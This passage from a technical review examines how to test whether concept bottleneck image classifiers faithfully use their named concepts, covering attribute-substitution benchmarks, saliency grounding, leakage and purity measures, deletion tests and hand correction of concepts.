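The increases in error were small, so a user might never notice most of them. But people will rarely correct all 50 concepts, so the error after some corrections matters more to them than the error after all of them. A low harm score wouldn't show that the explanation is faithful, because a model can respond well to corrections and still get most of its evidence from unnamed units.

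### Classifiers that receive only text

A text bottleneck appears to avoid hidden channels completely. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, the classifier receives only the captions, and training the classifier can't change the captions because the captioner is frozen. The paper calls the design "leakage-free" by construction.

The design guarantees that the classifier receives only the text, but not that it uses the text the way a reader would. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation a Trojan if it carries information in a form that people wouldn't expect, such as the number of commas. They tested for this in the two-part text classifiers described above by trying to predict each classifier's decision from the text's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On a news task with four classes, these features predicted the decision correctly 41% of the time when taken from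 the full articles and 43% to 48% when taken from only the words the selector had passed on. The selected words therefore contained more of these signals, though this doesn't prove that the predictors used them.

Training a captioner through the classification task gives it an incentive to hide a code in its text, for example in the punctuation. The repeated "musician" and "trombone" in Saifullah and colleagues' tuned text are a fairly obvious example. A frozen captioner has no such training incentive, but it can still infer attributes from the species instead of the photograph. If it recognises a Black Tern, it may describe black underparts because the species usually has them, even when this bird's are white. Removing the species name from the caption, as *Caption Bottleneck Models* does, leaves those attributes in place. The caption would then faithfully record what the classifier received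 but describe the photograph poorly.

Omissions mean something different here than in a reference caption. If the classifier's only input leaves out a visible bill, the explanation should leave it out too. The missing bill may make the prediction worse, but it doesn't make the explanation less faithful to the classifier.

A feature that the caption omits can still affect the prediction in two ways. The captioner may have used the bill to recognise the bird and then chosen other words accordingly, so the bill influenced the prediction without appearing in the text. The classifier can also learn from the absence of a word. Suppose that captions mention a crest for 80% of the photographs of one species and 10% of those of another. A caption that doesn't mention a crest is then 4.5 times as likely for the second species (0.9 against 0.2), so the classifier should favour that species even if the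 crest is visible in the photograph. A reader who checks only the words in the caption won't find this reason for the prediction.

Omissions also matter when the user sees a shorter explanation than the text the classifier received, as with the phrase lists in *Caption Bottleneck Models*. Deleting a phrase to see whether the class's score falls tests whether the classifier uses it, which concept precision can't do. But the paper extracts phrases only from training images that the model classified correctly, so the list can't explain a mistake and may omit a phrase that matters for one unusual bird.

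How serious such gaps are depends on how the list is presented. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish a summary, which should contain everything that informed the decision, from evidence, which only has to support it. "Black bill" and "forked tail" can be good evidence for a tern even if the classifier used ten other phrases. The same two phrases would be unfaithful if they were presented as the whole basis for the prediction, even if both were true of the bird and precision was therefore 1.0.

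## Tests that show what precision cannot

To find out whether a concept score comes from the named feature, and whether the prediction depends on that score, researchers have to change the image or the concept scores and measure the effect.

### Replacing one attribute

Suppose someone edits an image of a Blue Jay, changing only its crown from blue to yellow. A model that detects crown color should now predict "yellow crown" instead of "blue crown", while a model that infers concepts from the species will predict the same list as before. The second model's precision would hardly change. If its list has 20 concepts, all true of an ordinary Blue Jay, 19 of them are still true of the edited bird, so precision only falls from 1 to 0.95.

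Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) made 38,400 images of this kind in *SUB*. When they asked the image generator FLUX for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary Blue Jay. They therefore generated two pictures at once, one of the Blue Jay and one of a bird that more naturally has a yellow crown. Both pictures start from the same random noise, and the generator averages its estimates for the two wherever they are similar. It stops averaging towards the end so that the pictures can differ, and the researchers keep only the Blue Jay.

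SUB started with 500 generated images for each pairing of species and attribute. A vision-language model was used to discard failures, and the 50 images it was most confident about were kept. After people had checked a sample, 33 species and 32 attributes remained, in 768 pairings. Only 17 of the 32 attributes are among the 112 concepts that most CBMs use on CUB. For those 17, people judged 98.9% of SUB's labels correct.

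The benchmark has two scores:

S⁺ = share of images for which the model reports the new attribute

S⁻ = share of images for which the model does not report the old attribute

| Model | S⁺ | S⁻ | Old attribute still reported | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| The same, trained on image-level labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
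| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 45.7% | 87.2% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100% | 0% | 79.4% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

The two scores have to be read together, because the separate networks get a perfect S⁻ by reporting almost nothing. Every CBM had an S⁺ below 50%. Bader and colleagues stress this result and treat 50% as chance, but it is chance only for a model that reports half of all concepts. It seems fairer to compare how often a model reports the new attribute and the old one. The standard CBM reported the old attribute more often, as a species lookup would. CEM reported the new one far more often, so it responded to the change, although it missed more than half of the new attributes.

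CEM's advantage didn't hold up in a later test. Alshami and colleagues trained six CBMs, including a CEM, and ran them on SUB. All six predicted the old attribute more often than the new one (47.7% against 32.6% for CEM).

Vision-language models have a similar problem. When Bader and colleagues had CLIP choose one option from each attribute group, the larger version picked the new attribute for 45.5% of images and the old one for 26.8%. Random guessing would pick each about 9% of the time.

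SUB's main weakness is that models trained on photographs may handle generated images badly for reasons unrelated to the replaced attribute. Testing the models on generated birds with no replacement would show how much this matters. Another weakness is that lowering the threshold raises S⁺ and reduces S⁻. Comparing each concept's score before and after the replacement would avoid this dependence on the threshold.

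### Locating the evidence

SUB is one of several tests in *CBM-Bench*, the suite that Alshami and colleagues assembled. Another uses saliency maps to measure how much of the evidence for a concept lies on the named part:

grounding score = positive saliency inside the part / positive saliency in the whole image

A map spread evenly over the image would have a score equal to the fraction of the image that the part covers. For a reptile's tail in PartImageNet, a dataset with outlined object parts, this score would average 0.027.

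The table shows three of the six models. AR-CBM is a hard CBM that predicts concepts one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. Pascal-Part also has outlines of parts.

| Dataset | Model | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Standard CBM | 70% | 95% | 0.28 |
| CUB | CEM | 73% | 96% | 0.40 |
| CUB | AR-CBM | 72% | 96% | 0.38 |
| PartImageNet | Standard CBM | 71% | 99% | 0.11 |
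| PartImageNet | CEM | 75% | 98% | 0.15 |
| PartImageNet | AR-CBM | 9% | 98% | 0.16 |
| Pascal-Part | Standard CBM | 80% | 96% | 0.06 |
| Pascal-Part | CEM | 81% | 96% | 0.07 |
| Pascal-Part | AR-CBM | 58% | 97% | 0.07 |

On Pascal-Part, the standard CBM and CEM had high task and concept accuracy, but more than 90% of the saliency for a typical concept fell outside the named part. The CUB scores look better partly because the target is larger. The mask statistics in *CBM-Bench* are for whole birds, so the CUB score probably measures whether the saliency falls anywhere on the bird.

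These scores depend heavily on how the saliency map is made. The standard CBM's score on CUB was 0.28 with one method, 0.65 with a second and 0.22 with a third. The third method's ranking of the six models on CUB was essentially unrelated to the other two rankings.

Even a map in the right place doesn't prove that the score depends on the part. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* demonstrates this with a model trained in several ways. Two training losses push each concept's evidence map onto the annotated part. A third requires the score to fall more when the part is removed than when another area of the same bird is removed. The results on CUB were:

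| Losses added to concept and class training | Task accuracy | Concept mAP | Map peaks near the part | Part matters more than another area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 0.328 | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| The two map losses | 86.1% | 0.321 | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| All three | 85.9% | 0.320 | 98.4% | 96.1% |

For the last column, the researchers covered the named part with a plain colour, then did the same to areas of about the same size elsewhere on the bird. The figure is the share of cases in which covering the part lowered the score more than covering another area did. If the part had no special importance, the figure would be about 50%.

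The map losses moved the peak onto the right part almost every time, but the scores didn't depend on that part any more than before. This is possible because a deep network's features at one location can contain information from the rest of the image. Task accuracy and mAP barely changed across the three versions, so neither would have revealed the difference.

The 96.1% may be inflated because the third loss trains the model on a similar task, although the test covers parts differently. Covering a part also makes the image unnatural. The comparison area helps control for this, since general disruption should affect both scores.

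### Leakage and purity

Alshami and colleagues measure leakage with the formula that Moreau and colleagues applied to news articles. It compares how much a concept's score reveals about the class with how much the concept's true label does. The hard CBMs had almost no leakage, while the soft ones leaked more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part.

This test examines one concept at a time, so it misses information in combinations of concepts. It also can't detect a perfect species lookup when the reference is class-level labels, because the scores are identical to the labels and the measured leakage is zero.

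*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage for the whole model instead:

leakage = max(0, task accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts)

PartImageNet shows why this is useful. The dataset has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts reached about 12% accuracy. The standard CBM reached 71%, so about 59 points came from something other than the true yes-or-no concepts. AR-CBM reached 9%, so it had no such surplus over the classifier given the true concepts.

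The best possible accuracy has to be estimated, and the choice of labels can decide the result. With true class-level labels, nearly every bird in CUB can be identified, so no CBM could exceed the estimate by much. With image-level labels, Saralajew and colleagues identified only 37.5% of the birds in their test, so most CBMs would exceed the estimate by a large margin.

Purity measures whether each true concept matches one unit of the bottleneck much better than any other. For true concept c and unit u, Alshami and colleagues calculate

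agreement(c, u) = 1 / (1 + H(c|u) + H(u|c))

where H(c|u) is the uncertainty about c that remains once u is known. The purity of c is its highest agreement with any unit minus its second highest. If "a red head" has an agreement of 0.8 with one unit and 0.5 with the next best, its purity is 0.3. Hard CBMs had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets.

The formula does not use the units' names, so the imagined CBM with shuffled names would keep its full purity. A unit that is active exactly when the head is not red would also agree perfectly with "a red head". If two true concepts always occur together, even a perfect model has zero purity for both, because each concept matches two units equally well.

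### Deleting and inserting concepts

Deletion tests show which concepts a prediction uses. Alshami and colleagues set one concept's score to zero at a time and record how much the true class's total changes. They then delete concepts in order, from most to least influential, and plot task accuracy as they go. A small area under this curve means a few concepts account for most of the accuracy. Insertion tests start with every concept deleted and restore them in the same order.

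On CUB, the area was 0.10 for the standard CBM and 0.47 for CEM, although they classified about equally well. CEM spreads information over many concepts, so a bar chart of its top five would leave out much of what determined the predicted species. A small area can also be misleading. AR-CBM's area was 0.01 on PartImageNet, but its accuracy was only 9% before any deletion.

Setting a score to zero doesn't always remove the concept. In a hard CBM, zero means "absent", which can be evidence for a species. If the score is a logit, zero means a probability of 50%, and if it is standardised, zero is the average score.

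Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise this objection to deletion tests in general. They add that deletion can produce internal values unlike any the network normally has, so its output may reveal little about its usual behaviour. This second objection is weaker for a CBM with a linear class layer, where a concept's contribution doesn't depend on the other scores. But deletion still can't show whether the concept names are right, because shuffling them doesn't change the curve.

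### Checking the measures with random concepts

Kumar and Ahuja also tested the faithfulness measures themselves, using explanations added after training to ordinary networks, not CBMs. Each explanation is a set of concepts, which are directions in the network's internal values, with an importance for each. The measures recompute the network's output from the explanation, and a closer match to the original output counts as more faithful. An explanation made of random concepts should therefore score badly.

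They compared three explanations of an image classifier. The perfect one used the weights of the network's own final layer. Another kept those directions but had random importances, and in the last one both were random. The table shows how often the recomputed top class matched the network's:

| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
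| ICE's measure | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF (Kumar and Ahuja's measure) | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ConceptSHAP and ICE are earlier explanation methods, each published with its own measure. ConceptSHAP's measure gave the fully random explanation a far higher score than the perfect one. It involves training a small network, with about a million parameters, to reconstruct the original network's internal values from the concepts, and that network can learn to compensate for random concepts. ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so randomising them doesn't change the score.

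SURF multiplies each concept's score by its importance and adds up the results, with nothing to train. Because the top class can match by luck, it also compares the probabilities of all the classes:

error = ½ Σ |p(y) − p̂(y)|

where p(y) is the network's probability for class y and p̂(y) is the recomputed one. The error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.86 with random importances and 0.88 with everything random. Of seven existing explanation methods, the best still had an error of 0.20, although it matched the top class for 99.2% of images.

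A linear CBM would get a perfect SURF score whatever its concepts were named, because its contributions add up to the class totals by design. The equivalent check for CBMs is Schmalwasser and colleagues' comparison, in which random concepts gave almost the same accuracy as named ones. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the trained class layer and replaces that layer with a direct comparison between an image's concept scores and those of each class name, counting only the few concepts that match most strongly.

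If a model is almost as accurate with random concepts as with the named ones, its high accuracy isn't evidence that the named concepts are correct, though they may be.

### Correcting concepts by hand

Replacing predicted concept scores with true values tests whether the class layer uses the concepts as named. If it does, accuracy should rise. Moreau and colleagues infer from a fall in accuracy that the correction destroyed leaked information the model had relied on. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that supplying all the true concepts raised accuracy for three designs but sharply lowered it for the label-free CBM.

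In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on CUB. Their concept accuracy metric is a form of precision. For a bird with 30 true concepts, it is the share of the model's 30 highest-scoring concepts that are correct.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.4% | 58.9% | worse |
| Selvaraj and colleagues' model | 59.2% | 51.2% | worse |
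| SL-CBM | 83.7% | 60.9% | better |

More than two thirds of the concepts on the post-hoc CBM's list were correct, yet supplying the true concept values made its predictions worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that correcting concepts can do harm when a model hasn't learned them faithfully.

A difference in scale could have the same effect. Suppose a model's score for "a red head" is usually about 0.30 when the head is red and 0.25 when it isn't. Replacing these scores with 1 and 0 gives the class layer numbers it never received in training, so accuracy could fall even if the concept is correct. A fairer test would replace each score with the model's average score for images that have the concept, or for images that don't, depending on which group the image belongs to.

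A rise in accuracy after concepts are corrected can also be misleading. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on CUB rose steadily as more groups of concepts were corrected, and takes this as a sign of little leakage. But if the true values are class-level labels, each correction also reveals information about the species. A lookup model that mistook a tern for a gull would improve as its list of concepts was changed to match the tern's, even if none of its scores depended on the named parts.

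*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also tests models with deliberately wrong concept values. A model that relies on its displayed concepts should improve with the right values and get worse with the wrong ones, while a model that bypasses them should change little. On CUB, CEM gained less from right values than a standard CBM did, and lost less from wrong values than the paper's own design did. The paper calls this a test of responsiveness and warns against treating it as a direct measure of leakage.

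### Diagnosing one low-precision model

Suppose a model identifies 80% of CUB's birds correctly. For a typical photograph it has 40 active concepts, 8 of which match the image-level labels, so its precision is 0.20. Wrong labels, a poor threshold, correlated cues and leakage could each be responsible. If only one of them were, the tests should give these results:

| Test | Wrong labels | Poor threshold | Correlated cue | Leakage |
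|---|---|---|---|---|
| People recheck the concepts counted as false | most are visible | most are absent | most are absent | most are absent |
| Keep only the highest-scoring concepts | little change | precision rises sharply | some false concepts stay near the top | some false concepts stay near the top |
| Change only the named feature in the image | score changes | score changes | score barely changes | score changes, but its starting level depends on the species |
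| Compare with a classifier given the true concepts | similar accuracy | similar accuracy | model is better if the cue reveals the species | model is much better |

The labels should be checked first, because every later test relies on them. People could take 200 of the concepts counted as false and check whether they are visible in the photographs. If 150 were visible, then about 24 of the 32 false concepts per photograph would be correct, and precision would be 0.80. If only 25 were visible, about 4 more concepts per photograph would be correct and precision would rise only to 0.30, so label errors would explain only a small part of the low precision.

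The next step is to keep only the ten highest-scoring concepts. If precision rose to 0.80, the model would mostly need a stricter threshold. If it rose only to 0.40, the original threshold would have lowered precision, but six of the ten highest-scoring concepts would still be false.

Editing the photographs can show what those six depend on. Suppose "a red head" is often active for birds with brown heads. Turning red heads brown might lower its score by only 0.1 standard deviations, while changing the wing pattern lowers it by 0.9. The score would then depend mainly on the wings, probably because the model has learned which wing patterns belong to red-headed species.

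Finally, suppose a classifier trained on the rechecked concepts identifies 45% of the birds. The model identifies 80%, so the true concepts don't explain 35 points of its accuracy. This is leakage in the broad sense, but the wing cue could be its source, since a score that depends on wings contains information about the species.

To find out where the extra information is, the developer can round every score to 0 or 1 and retrain the class layer. If accuracy drops to 50%, most of the extra information was in small variations between scores, and a hard CBM would remove much of it. If accuracy stays near 80%, the pattern of active concepts is enough to identify the species. Hard scores wouldn't help then, and the model would need training images in which head colour and wing pattern vary independently.
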